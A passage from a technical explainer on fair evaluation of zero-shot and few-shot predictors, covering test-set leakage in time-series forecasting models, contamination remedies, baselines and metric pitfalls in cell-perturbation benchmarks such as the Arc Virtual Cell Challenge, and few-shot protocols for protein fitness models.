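| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 9 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10, the smallest number tested |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 |
| Moirai, small version | None up to 320 |

Neither of the two models tested after a single exposure showed a detectable effect. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original pretraining included each individual day of a gauge's record about once, but almost never a whole test window. That would explain why they found so little in the released models. The planted windows were also much easier to memorise than ordinary training data, because they made up 19% of the new training set and came at the end of training.

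Indirect leakage was clearest in TimesFM. After 40 exposures to near-copies of rainfall windows, or 20 exposures to series that blended those windows with other rainfall, the model improved on the original windows, which it had never seen. The evidence for indirect leakage was weak or absent in the other models.

### Why the two results are compatible

The audit found large advantages from leakage and the rain-gauge study found little or none, but they measured different things. The audit removed whole datasets from pretraining, which takes away both the exact values and general patterns, such as the daily cycle of traffic in a particular city. In the rain-gauge study, both groups came from the same network and the same years, so any benefit from general patterns cancelled out.

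Moirai may illustrate this difference. The original version did much better than the retrained one on the leaked datasets, yet Moirai showed no memory of the planted rainfall windows after 320 exposures, so it may have gained mainly from learning what each dataset is like. The evidence is incomplete because Yang and colleagues couldn't train the large version of Moirai stably, and the small version had gained only 4 points from leakage in the earlier comparison.

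The number of exposures also matters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test (*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, 2026). Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and rose more for larger models. Yang and colleagues note that even one copy measurably lowered these models' loss on the test. Yang and colleagues' own result therefore can't be taken as a general rule, even for a single exposure.

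### Why newer data may be a poor control

Data recorded after a model's release can't have been in its training set, so one check is to compare the model's score on newer data with its score on older, possibly leaked data. A difference between the two scores is not necessarily due to leakage.

Yang and colleagues also tested Chronos on rainfall windows starting in June 2024 or later, from the same pool of neighbouring gauges. The 46-million-parameter model's average loss was 124.4 on these windows, compared with 134.7 on the older ones. Neither set was in the training files, so the newer windows were simply easier, and the difference in loss was about twice that between the neighbouring gauges and the gauges in the files. Someone who compared only the leaked windows with the new ones might have concluded that training on a gauge made the forecasts worse.

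Before running any model, the researchers checked whether simple properties of the windows, such as the share of dry days, could tell the groups apart. These properties separated the newer data from the older data, because the rainfall itself had changed, but they did not separate neighbouring gauges. In another field, newer data might be harder to predict, and a model that had never seen the older data would then look contaminated because it scored better on that data.

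A control from the same period is therefore better where one exists. Testing a model trained on neither group also helps, since leakage can't explain a difference that this model shows too. Newer data are still useful for comparing models, as long as every model forecasts the same data.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The training files | Misses altered copies |
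| Membership detection | Access to the model | May miss data seen only a few times |
| Fresh test | Data from after all training | Later models may train on it |
| Private test | An organiser who keeps the answers secret | Developers can't study their errors in detail |
| Self-reported overlap | Honest and complete records | Nobody else may be able to check them |
| Score replacement | Reliable reports and a clean substitute model | Hides real strengths on affected tasks |

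**Corpus search** gives the strongest evidence that test data were in training. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared embeddings of test images with those of about 400 million images in LAION, a collection used for pretraining. In a trial, its threshold, set strictly to avoid false alarms, caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the test data were not in training.

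The search identified 2,281 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as near-copies of images in LAION. A model pretrained on LAION classified 67.7% of these correctly without further training, compared with 53.5% of the rest. Part of this difference may be because widely copied images are easier to recognise. The near-copies made up less than 5% of the test, so they raised the overall score by only 0.6 points, to 54.2%, but a change of that size could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

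**Membership detection** infers from a model's behaviour whether it trained on particular data. The simplest methods look for unusually low loss. This works poorly for time series because a model may forecast a smooth seasonal series well without having seen it. On the rain gauges, four loss-based detectors had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The same detectors reached at least 0.99 on exact copies that the model had seen 320 times, so they could detect strong memorisation but not the exposure in Chronos's original training.

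Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, fine-tune the model briefly on a whole dataset and measure how quickly its loss falls:

efficiency = (share of the original loss removed) / (distance that the weights moved)

If a model was pretrained on a dataset, fine-tuning it on that dataset should change its weights only slightly. An easy dataset can produce the same result, so the method also fine-tunes other models that weren't trained on the dataset and compares their efficiency. Li and colleagues report that it detects leaked datasets better than ten methods adapted from language models. However, they had to rely on developers' lists of training data to decide which datasets were leaked. For the first version of Moirai, these lists left only five clean datasets out of 137, too few to estimate the method's false-alarm rate for that model.

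Even a reliable detector shows only that a model saw the data, not how much this improved its score. Yang and colleagues bound that improvement, but a study like theirs needs the training files and a good control group.

Fresh or private test data removes the need to search the training data for test examples. Meyer and colleagues recommend that every test observation be dated after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This prevents leakage both from the test data itself and from related series covering the same period. A contest can instead withhold its answers, as Arc did with its six cell lines. This rules out direct leakage of those answers, but models may still have trained on related data.

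Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) point out in *fev-bench* that private tests and live forecasts are inconvenient for developing models. Organisers of private tests must limit the number of submissions, and developers can't see which series their model forecasts badly. With live forecasts, developers may have to wait months for the answers.

Shchur and colleagues chose **self-reported overlap** for fev-bench, a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. Anyone who submits a pretrained model must report, for each task, whether the model was trained on any part of the dataset, including the task's training portion. Hourly and daily versions of the same measurements count as different datasets, although Meyer and colleagues argue that training on one and testing on the other is indirect leakage.

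fev-bench handles reported overlaps by **score replacement**. It discards a model's score on each affected task and substitutes the score of Chronos-Bolt, which had no reported overlap. Dropping the task for that model alone would leave the models' averages covering different tasks, while dropping it for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new overlap.

The replacement pulls a model's average towards that of Chronos-Bolt. Suppose a model's error is 10% lower than Chronos-Bolt's on every task, and it has reported overlap on 28 of the 100, as Moirai-2.0 did. Fev-bench averages ratios of errors by multiplying them and taking a root, so the average ratio becomes:

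0.9^0.72 × 1^0.28 ≈ 0.927

The model's lead falls from 10% to about 7%. A model worse than Chronos-Bolt would gain from the same rule. But the rule seems to have had little effect on the ranking. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had a reported overlap, the remaining models ranked in the same order. Some of the benchmark's creators helped to develop Chronos-Bolt and the top-ranked model, Chronos-2, so it is more important that others can check the reported overlaps.

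### What to claim when the training data are unknown

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that a zero-shot score is meaningful only with a statement of what information the model could use, including its pretraining data and anything it can look up while making a prediction. A model that did not see the test during pretraining can still find the answers if it searches a database that contains them.

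When developers don't disclose a model's training data, evaluators can't claim that the target variant was new to the model. They can still say that they gave the model no labelled examples of that variant, and some tests may support further claims.

| What the evaluators know | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| They supplied no labelled target examples | The score before adaptation, with earlier exposure unknown |
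| The test answers were secret until after training | No direct leakage of those answers, though the model may know the variant from other data |
| All test observations postdate the training data of every model | No leakage from the test period, though older data from the same variant may have been in training |
| A membership detector found nothing | Nothing more, unless the detector also works at realistic numbers of exposures |

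If two models have undisclosed training data, one may score higher only because it has seen more of the test. Evaluators can't rule this out by citing a small leakage effect measured in another model, because models differ in how readily they memorise. Even among the forecasting models that memorised exact copies, some needed ten times as many exposures as others.

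## Scoring the zero-shot predictor against fair baselines

Before the test, evaluators fix every choice that affects the predictions, to keep target labels out of the zero-shot score. They then compare the result with simple baselines that had the same information. These baselines matter because averages of known responses have often matched or beaten large models at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes.

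### What to fix before the test

| Choice | How to make it at k = 0 | What breaks the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Compare wordings on source tasks | Keeping the wording that does best on target examples |
| Threshold | Set it on held-out source variants | Moving it until the target score peaks |
| Preprocessing | Fit it on source data and any permitted unlabelled target data | Choosing the method with the lowest target error |
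| Model and stopping point | Use validation variants | Submitting whichever version scores best on the target |

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 50 labelled target examples, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. Chance alone will give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the prompts make independent errors, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 82% on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same examples, so the highest score is usually less inflated. The team can still use the prompt it chose, but it should report a budget of k = 50 and score the prompt on a separate query set.

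A team can also use labels without seeing them. On the live leaderboard of the Arc Institute's 2026 contest, a team that kept its higher-scoring versions was tuning on the hidden responses, so its leaderboard score was no longer strictly zero-shot. The final ranking avoided this because Arc kept the final three lines off the leaderboard and scheduled their release for two weeks before the deadline.

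The rules also need to state which unlabelled target data a model may use. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such data can help in *VCBench*, a benchmark for models of cell responses. They trained six models on four K562 datasets and tested them on K562 data from another study. Using untreated cells to adjust the training data to the new study's scale raised the share of gene changes predicted in the correct direction from 57.4% to between 61.4% and 63.0%, depending on the method. The adjustment used no responses from the test study, so the test was still zero-shot. But comparing an adjusted model with an unadjusted one would partly measure the adjustment, so every method in a comparison should have the same untreated cells.

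### Choosing a baseline

A fair baseline uses the same training data as the model and depends on what is new in the test.

| What is new | Simple baseline |
|---|---|
| A knockdown in a familiar cell line | The average response to other knockdowns in that line |
| A cell line, with familiar knockdowns | The average response to the same knockdown in the source lines |
| A pair of genes, each familiar alone | The sum of the two separate responses |
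| Any of these | No change from the untreated cells |

The "no change" baseline is often too easy to beat. In a new cell line, a model could beat it by copying the response that other researchers measured in K562. Only a comparison with the second baseline in the table can show whether the model adds anything to that response.

### Why averages score well

Only about 1–10% of measured genes typically respond strongly to a genetic change, according to *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction*. Suppose a knockdown changes 50 of 1,000 genes by one unit each and leaves the rest alone. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Now take a model that finds all 50 genes and predicts half of each change, but is wrong by 0.25 on each of the other 950 genes. Its error is:

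(50 × 0.5² + 950 × 0.25²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.072

The model identifies every affected gene, yet it scores worse than a prediction made without any information about the knockdown. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore pushes its predictions towards the average, a failure known as mean collapse.

Different knockdowns also have some effects in common. For example, many of them may slow the cells' growth. One can write the response to knockdown t as a shared part m plus a specific part sₜ:

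μₜ = m + sₜ

If the shared part accounts for 64% of the variation across genes and is unrelated to the specific part, predicting m for every knockdown gives a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8. A model can therefore reach 0.8 without using the identity of the knocked-down gene.

### The dispute over deep learning

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported in *Nature Methods* that deep learning did not yet outperform simple linear baselines at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. In their test, as summarised in Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), five foundation models and two other deep learning models predicted the effect of turning up two genes at once. All seven had larger errors than the additive baseline, which adds the effects of turning up each gene alone, and none beat a prediction of no change. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* mentions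 a similar 2025 result, in which embeddings from pretrained cell models offered limited improvement over simple baselines.

Miller, Mejia and colleagues replied in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026 that deep models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics. Calibrating a metric means scoring two controls with it before comparing models. The negative control is a prediction with no specific information, such as the average response. The positive control contains the right answer apart from measurement noise, as a repeat of the experiment would. A metric that hardly separates the two controls can't be expected to separate a good model from a poor one.

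Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *AmbiModBench* that squared error can favour a prediction close to the average over one with more of the right pattern. For 490 knockdowns in K562, they mixed the average response with a second measurement of the correct response in varying proportions, then compared each mixture with separate cells that had received the same knockdown. Squared error was lowest when the second measurement made up only 20% of the mixture, because a larger share also added more noise. Correlation and recovery of the 20 most affected genes kept improving up to 100%.

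Which side a comparison supports also depends on the model. In *Beyond Independent Genes*, Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing methods and their own, scBIG, on new pairs of familiar genes. The table shows some of their results. The differential expression score (DES) measures whether a model identifies the correct set of affected genes.

| Method | Correlation, all genes | Correlation, affected genes | DES | Mean absolute error |
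|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.621 | 0.708 | 0.319 | 0.123 |
| Linear with scGPT embeddings | 0.693 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.094 |
| scGPT | 0.441 | 0.442 | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| GEARS | 0.713 | 0.507 | 0.622 | 0.079 |
| CellFlow | 0.789 | 0.728 | 0.811 | 0.078 |
| scBIG | 0.850 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.069 |

scGPT, a foundation model, does worse than the plain linear method in every column. GEARS and CellFlow beat both linear methods on three measures, but not on the correlation for affected genes. scBIG beats them on all four. Its developers ran the comparison, and their table doesn't list the additive baseline by that name, so it doesn't settle whether scBIG would have passed the 2025 test.

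### Separating shared from specific responses

Huang and colleagues remove the benefit of the shared response by scoring the model and the average of its training responses on the same knockdown, then subtracting:

dₜ = S(model's prediction, measured response) − S(training average, measured response)

S can be any score for which higher is better. Huang and colleagues mainly use the share of the 100 most strongly changed genes whose direction of change the model predicts correctly. A positive average dₜ means that the model has learned something about individual knockdowns.

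The tests used new gene targets in familiar cell lines. In RPE1, the best method was kernel ridge regression, which draws mainly on training knockdowns of genes with similar proteins. It beat the training average by 2.31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 3.18, so it predicted the correct direction for about two more genes in every 100. K562 showed no detectable gain. The third dataset, Norman, had only 21 test targets per split, and the interval for its gain included zero.

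The only neural network in the study didn't beat the training average on any dataset. But the researchers trained it with a single configuration, so this is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

The gain from kernel ridge was 0.01 points with 10% of the RPE1 training knockdowns and 2.38 points with all of them. Huang and colleagues argue that the gain depends on how well the training genes cover the space around the test genes, not on how many there are. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because adding random knockdowns increases both the coverage and the number of training genes.

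A comparison by Wang and colleagues now provides stronger evidence that a large model can beat the average response. CellGemma was the only broad model to do so. The best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31% of the achievable signal, slightly less than the average response did. CellGemma learned to predict departures from the average, so it would have gained nothing by copying the average.

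### VCBench and less familiar cells

Mao and colleagues compared six published predictors (CPA, BioLORD, SAMS-VAE, scLAMBDA, PRNet and GenePert) and three reference baselines on data from seven studies. Of the baselines, Linear Additive adds a learned shift to the untreated cells' gene activity, Latent Additive does the same with compressed versions of the data, and Decoder Only predicts from the description of the intervention alone.

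In one test, the models predicted how unseen cancer cell lines respond to drugs, using data on 170 lines and three drugs. The researchers held out whole lines, either at random or by choosing lines whose untreated cells were far from the training lines in the embeddings of a pretrained model, STACK. The training, validation and test sets were the same sizes in both cases. In another test, the models predicted the effect of turning up single genes in K562 cells, and the researchers chose distant genes using embeddings of the proteins they encode.

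The table shows how the average scores changed when Mao and colleagues replaced random holdouts with distant ones.

| Measure | New cell lines | New genes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured responses | −3% | −7% |
| Overlap between the predicted and measured 50 most affected genes | −21% | −23% |
| Mean squared error | Slightly lower | About 10% lower |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 21% would take an overlap of 0.40 to about 0.32. The models were worse at finding the affected genes in the distant cell lines, which is often what a biologist needs. Judging by correlation alone would miss this, because correlation was almost as high as before, and squared error improved slightly. In the cell-line test, all nine models also predicted the direction of change less accurately in each of three repeats.

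The distant lines may be harder to predict for reasons besides distance, as in other tests that vary distance. The lower squared error could come from weaker responses, which tend to produce smaller errors.

High correlation was even less informative for new donors. Immune cells from all eight donors received the same treatment. Under the distant split, every model had a correlation above 0.9, but the overlap for the 50 most affected genes was only about 0.35.

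Mao and colleagues grouped the test gene pairs in K562 by how many of the two genes had appeared in training, either alone or in another pair. They then checked the direction of change for the most strongly affected 1% of genes with a significant response.

| Genes of the pair seen in training | Predictions in the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| None | About 36% |
| One | About 29% |
| Both | About 23% |

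Guessing would get about 50% of the directions right, so the models had learned something useful even for pairs of two new genes. But when both genes were familiar, the models still got almost a quarter of the directions wrong, and each found fewer than ten of the 50 most affected genes (an overlap below 0.20). Each group contains different pairs, which may also differ in difficulty.

The simple baselines remained competitive. On average over six measures, Linear Additive ranked best for new donors and Latent Additive for new drugs, and no model came first in all four kinds of task. Similarly, whether ExPert or BiPert-ID did better depended on the kind of novelty.

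### When metrics disagree

| Measure | What a prediction can get wrong and still score well |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Which genes respond |
| Correlation | The part specific to this intervention |
| Direction of change | The size of the changes |
| Distance between the overall distributions of gene changes | Which gene each change belongs to |

Huang and colleagues confirmed the last row by shuffling the predicted changes among the genes. Two such distances stayed exactly the same.

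In VCBench's hardest drug test, CPA predicted the correct direction for about 81% of affected genes, but its predicted responses were on average less than 30% of the measured size. Linear Additive came closest to the right size but predicted the right direction only 49% of the time. A laboratory could use CPA to predict which genes a drug will turn up, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how strongly they will respond.

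Improving one score can also lower another. Mao and colleagues changed PRNet's training objective from matching individual cells to matching the overall distribution of cells. Direction accuracy rose from 79.3% to 88.0%, but the overlap for the 50 most affected genes fell from 14.4% to 4.4%.

The Arc Institute scored the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge on three metrics, including mean absolute error. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, but the scoring rule did not penalise this, so leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

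One of those, the perturbation discrimination score, checks whether a prediction is closer to the measured response for its own knockdown than to the responses for others. Teams found that they could raise it by multiplying their predictions by a large number. Let p_g be the predicted change in gene g, y_g the measured change and c the multiplier. When c is large enough, the distance between prediction and measurement becomes:

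Σ |c·p_g − y_g| = c·Σ |p_g| − Σ sign(p_g)·y_g

The first term on the right doesn't depend on which knockdown produced the response y, so it doesn't affect which response is closest. Only the second term does, and it depends on the predicted directions but not the predicted sizes. A model that predicts directions well and sizes poorly therefore scores better after the multiplication, although its predictions become less realistic.

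gmdbioinformatics reports in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that random data sometimes outscored the top models after transformations that participants had discovered. Organisers can catch this before a contest by scoring random data and rescaled predictions. Simple methods also did well, but such transformations don't fully explain why, since Arc says teams still needed real biological signal to reach the top. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a simple regression model that led the leaderboard for a time and finished 15th.

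### Results of the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc ranked teams in the 2026 zero-shot contest by combining six metrics. The DNA-sequencing company Illumina (2026) announced in November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. DeepTech深科技 gives the top scores as 0.4399 for Illumina; 0.3348 for FlowState, a team of two independent researchers; and 0.3263 for the X-team from the drug company Xaira. Only 0.0198 separated second place from seventh.

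The top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells, then adjusted them to the untreated state of the new cell line. Illumina could draw on its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines and gave more weight to the experiments it judged more relevant. FlowState combined 222 public datasets and used no pretrained foundation model. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined the model's output with measured responses instead of submitting it directly.

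The fair baseline for this contest is therefore the response to the same knockdown in another cell line. At the awards event, David Burke of Arc said that current models don't yet add much information to such a measurement. His assessment is a more useful guide to progress than the winning score of 0.44, which doesn't show how much of the result came from copying.

Small score differences between teams also warrant caution. Arc found that changing only how a team turned its predicted averages into individual cells could move its score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

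The models also predicted too many affected genes. In the leaderboard lines, a knockdown typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, while Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. A team could reduce this number with a stricter threshold, but choosing the threshold from the measured counts in the target lines would break the zero-shot condition. Counts from source lines are allowed, though a threshold based on them may not suit the target lines. The models did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a brain-cancer line in the final test, where the median was 102 affected genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines.

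### When the zero-shot score is too low

A language model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. This lowers the zero-shot score and can inflate the gain from examples, because one worked example shows the expected format as well as the task.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five language models, most of them small, on sorting 200 news articles into four categories. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score of 0.525 with no examples and 0.865 with one, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the improvement to the model learning the answer format. This is plausible, since a single article can't teach four categories. But they infer it from the scores and don't report how many of this model's answers were unreadable.

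They do report this for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their first scoring program failed to find a category in many of the model's answers, so they wrote a more flexible program and scored the model again.

| Examples in the prompt | Unreadable answers, first program | F1, first program | F1, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
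| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

The first program made the zero-shot score 0.11 too low. It also exaggerated the harm from adding examples. Five examples appeared to lower the score by 0.54, but they lowered it by only 0.12 with the corrected program.

The cause of the unreadable answers is still unclear. Dwivedi and Soni say that the first program missed categories inside longer sentences, but the code they published would have found them. Their example of a long answer also seems to exceed their limit of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

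Evaluators can test the scoring program on source tasks before the zero-shot test and report the share of answers it cannot read beside the score. They can also show the model the answer format with a solved example from a source task, which uses no target labels. Scoring only the readable answers is less reliable, because the model may give unreadable answers more often on difficult questions. If evaluators correct the program after the test, they should rescore every model with the new version and not choose between versions by their scores.

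Another check is to ask easy control questions in the same form as the test. Nezhurina et al. (2026) did this in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* after many models failed a short common-sense maths problem. They used the control questions to rule out basic trouble reading the language or numbers as the cause.

### Testing familiar and new classes together

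Zero-shot image tests often ask the classifier to choose only among new classes. In use, it may have to choose among familiar classes too, and it will often prefer those because it trained on them. Researchers then measure its accuracy separately on images from seen classes, A_s, and unseen classes, A_u, and combine the two with the harmonic mean:

H = 2 × A_s × A_u / (A_s + A_u)

F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula. The harmonic mean is high only if both accuracies are high:

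| Classifier | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Developers can often raise H by subtracting a constant from the classifier's scores for all seen classes, so that it chooses unseen classes more often. As with any threshold, choosing the constant on labelled images of the target classes breaks the zero-shot condition. Developers can instead choose it on source classes that they hold out and treat as unseen.

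Papers should report the two accuracies beside H, because H weights them equally regardless of how often familiar and unseen classes appear in use. If 95% of the images show familiar classes, the first classifier will be right 86% of the time and the second only 59%, despite its much higher H.

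## Drawing the few examples and adapting the model

To draw a learning curve, evaluators have to score the same model on one query set with several different numbers of labelled target examples, and account for every target label that influenced the result.

### The order of the work

Suppose a laboratory has measured 300 knockdowns in a new cell line and wants to know how much 5, 10, 20 or 40 of them would improve a model trained on other lines.

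1. **Fix the query set.** Set aside 100 knockdowns and use them only for scoring.
2. **Draw a support set from the rest.** Shuffle the other 200 and take the first 40.
3. **Nest the smaller budgets.** Use the first 5, 10 and 20 of those 40 as the smaller support sets.
4. **Repeat the draw.** Shuffle the 200 again, for five draws in all.
5. **Adapt.** For each draw and budget, start afresh from the original model.
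6. **Score.** Test the original model and the 20 adapted ones on the same 100 knockdowns.

Nested budgets keep the first 10 examples when the budget grows to 20. If the two sets were drawn separately, a lucky set of 10 could beat an unlucky set of 20. Repeating the draw matters because results at small budgets depend heavily on which examples are drawn. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, adapted an image model to satellite photographs using one labelled image per class. Its accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80% depending on which images they drew.

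The support and query sets should also differ as they will in practice. For example, they can cover separate positions, as in ProteinGym's position splits.

### When the test changes with the budget

Some researchers create a few-shot test by moving examples from the zero-shot test set into the training set. *STRAND* (2026) did this for a model that predicts the effect of a knockdown from the DNA sequence at the targeted site. Each knockdown is a variant and each cell is an example. For the zero-shot test, the model was trained without any cells from the test knockdowns. For the few-shot test, the researchers moved five cells per test knockdown into the training set and trained the model again.

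In K562, this removed 1,340 of 62,573 test cells, so the two scores come from slightly different test sets. The measured response to a knockdown is an average over cells, so having fewer cells makes it noisier. The original experiments had a median of 121 cells per knockdown in K562 and 72 in RPE1. At those medians, removing five cells raises the standard error of the average by about 2% in K562 and 4% in RPE1.

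A baseline that predicts the average training response for every knockdown can show whether this matters, because the five cells hardly affect its predictions. The table gives averages over three cell lines, including a discrimination score, which measures whether the predictions distinguish one knockdown from another.

| Measure | Baseline, zero-shot | Baseline, five cells | Model, zero-shot | Model, five cells |
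|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (chance is 0.5) | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.517 | 0.710 |
| Correlation of gene changes | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correct direction of change | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.725 | 0.769 |

The baseline's scores stayed the same, so the change of test set can't explain the model's gain of 0.19 in discrimination. The same protocol would be riskier with less data, because if each knockdown had only 15 cells, losing five would raise the standard error by 22%.

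A larger problem is that a laboratory would have to perform all 267 of the K562 test knockdowns to collect five cells for each, so it would measure fewer cells but perform just as many interventions. The test shows how well the model can complete a rough measurement of a knockdown, not whether measuring ten knockdowns helps it predict others. The comparison also omits the natural baseline, which is the average of the five cells.

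In *Enhancing efficiency of protein language models with minimal wet-lab data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned 87 ProteinGym experiments into a few-shot benchmark. For each experiment, they drew a support set of 20 single mutants at random, added 20 more at a time up to 100, and repeated the process five times. They used all the remaining mutants as the test set. The experiments have about 17,000 mutants on average, so removing 100 usually changes the test set little. The test set can change much more when it excludes everything related to the support set.

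A harder version of the test used only single mutants at positions absent from the support set. In a protein with 100 positions, a support set of 20 would leave about 82 such positions, but a support set of 100 would leave only about 36. The scores of the unadapted models visibly changed with the size of the support set, although these models received no examples. Reserving some positions for the query set before drawing any support examples would have prevented this.

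The opposite mistake is to leave the support examples in the test set. In *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training*, Teufel, Kollasch and colleagues (2025) tested the model on every mutant in an experiment at every support-set size, including up to 128 mutants whose labels it had received. In an experiment with 1,000 mutants, 128 would be 13% of the test set.

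This can also happen in the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues measured the 20 mutants of a DNA-copying enzyme that a model ranked highest, fine-tuned the model on the results, and measured its new top 20. The average melting temperature rose by more than 1 °C, and the share of mutants better than the original enzyme rose by 25%. But only nine of the improved mutants on the second list were new, so some of the improvement may come from recommending mutants that had already worked.

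### What to change in the model

| Form of adaptation | What changes | With a small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Only the input | Cannot damage the weights, but the model may make little use of the examples |
| Linear layer | The weights on the model's existing features | Quick, but can overfit if there are many features |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | A restricted correction to the model's weights | Can work with tens of examples |
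| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | May destroy what the model knew, depending on the objective and settings |
| Penalised correction | The source model's weights or predictions, with a penalty on large changes | Stays near the zero-shot model if the penalty is strong enough |

**Low-rank fine-tuning**, or LoRA, keeps the original table of weights W₀ and adds the product of two narrow tables:

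W = W₀ + B·A

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. LoRA adjusts only 32,000 if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. B starts at zero, so training begins from the zero-shot model.

**A penalised correction** limits how far the model moves from its starting weights θ₀. One version chooses the new weights θ that minimise:

error on the support set + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

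A very large λ leaves the model almost unchanged, while λ = 0 removes the penalty. Another version keeps the source model fixed and adds a penalised correction to its predictions.

Teufel and colleagues compared several few-shot methods on proteins unlike those in their training data. Their model, PRIMO, can take labelled mutants as input, or first fine-tune on them for 25 steps and discard the new weights after prediction. Ridge regression fits a penalised linear layer, here with a zero-shot score among its inputs. The Gaussian process starts from the same score and learns a correction to it. The table shows average Spearman correlations for different numbers of labelled mutants.

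| Method | k = 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMO, examples as input | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| PRIMO, fine-tuned first | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Ridge regression | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian process | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Giving PRIMO more examples as input had almost no effect after the first four. The researchers suspect that its 116 training experiments were too few for it to learn to use examples from a new protein. Fine-tuning on four labels did slightly worse than zero-shot prediction, but fine-tuning on 32 or more did much better.

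The Gaussian process result is more surprising, because a method that starts from the zero-shot score should be hard to make worse. A likely reason is that it must also learn from the support set how large a correction to make, and four labels are too few to estimate this reliably.

For image models, Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, kept a linear layer from overfitting by training it on blends of source and target images. Their method, MixPro, pairs each source image with a random target image of the same class and combines their embeddings:

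blend = (1 − s) · source embedding + s · target embedding

The layer learns only from source images at s = 0 and only from target images at s = 1. The best s is higher when the target differs more from the source, and lower when the target examples are fewer or noisier. With two target images per class, MixPro beat earlier methods by an average of 4.3% on eight datasets.

### What 20 to 100 labelled mutants added

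Zhou and colleagues tested how the objective and the number of adjustable weights affect the adaptation of ESM-2, a protein language model. Fine-tuning all its weights to minimise squared error made it much worse than the zero-shot model. LoRA, which adjusts far fewer weights, lowered performance less with the same objective, but needed 80 labelled mutants to match the zero-shot score. Training LoRA to rank the mutants rather than predict their exact values gave better results than both methods at every training-set size from 20 to 100 mutants.

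Their full method, FSFP, trains the model on other data before adapting it to the support set. These data are experimental results for the two most similar proteins and estimates, derived from related natural sequences, of how the target protein's mutations affect it. With 20 labelled mutants, FSFP raised the protein models' average correlation on single mutants by nearly 0.1 over their zero-shot scores, while ridge regression gave no noticeable improvement. With 100 mutants, FSFP clearly improved predictions at positions absent from the support set, but ridge regression still did not.

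FSFP beat every alternative tested on ESM-2, with a p-value of at most 0.0079. This is the smallest value the test can give when comparing five draws with five others, and it means that FSFP's worst draw beat each alternative's best. The test accounts for luck in drawing the mutants, but does not show whether the result would hold for other proteins.

The practice stage could also bring in labels that aren't counted. ProteinGym contains several experiments on some proteins, so a search for the most similar protein could find the target itself. Teufel and colleagues found that PRIMO's zero-shot correlation on one yeast protein was 0.74 when its training data included 2,633 measurements of the same protein from other experiments, and 0.30 when those measurements were left out. But FSFP's success doesn't depend entirely on such data, because the version without the practice stage also beat the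 zero-shot model.

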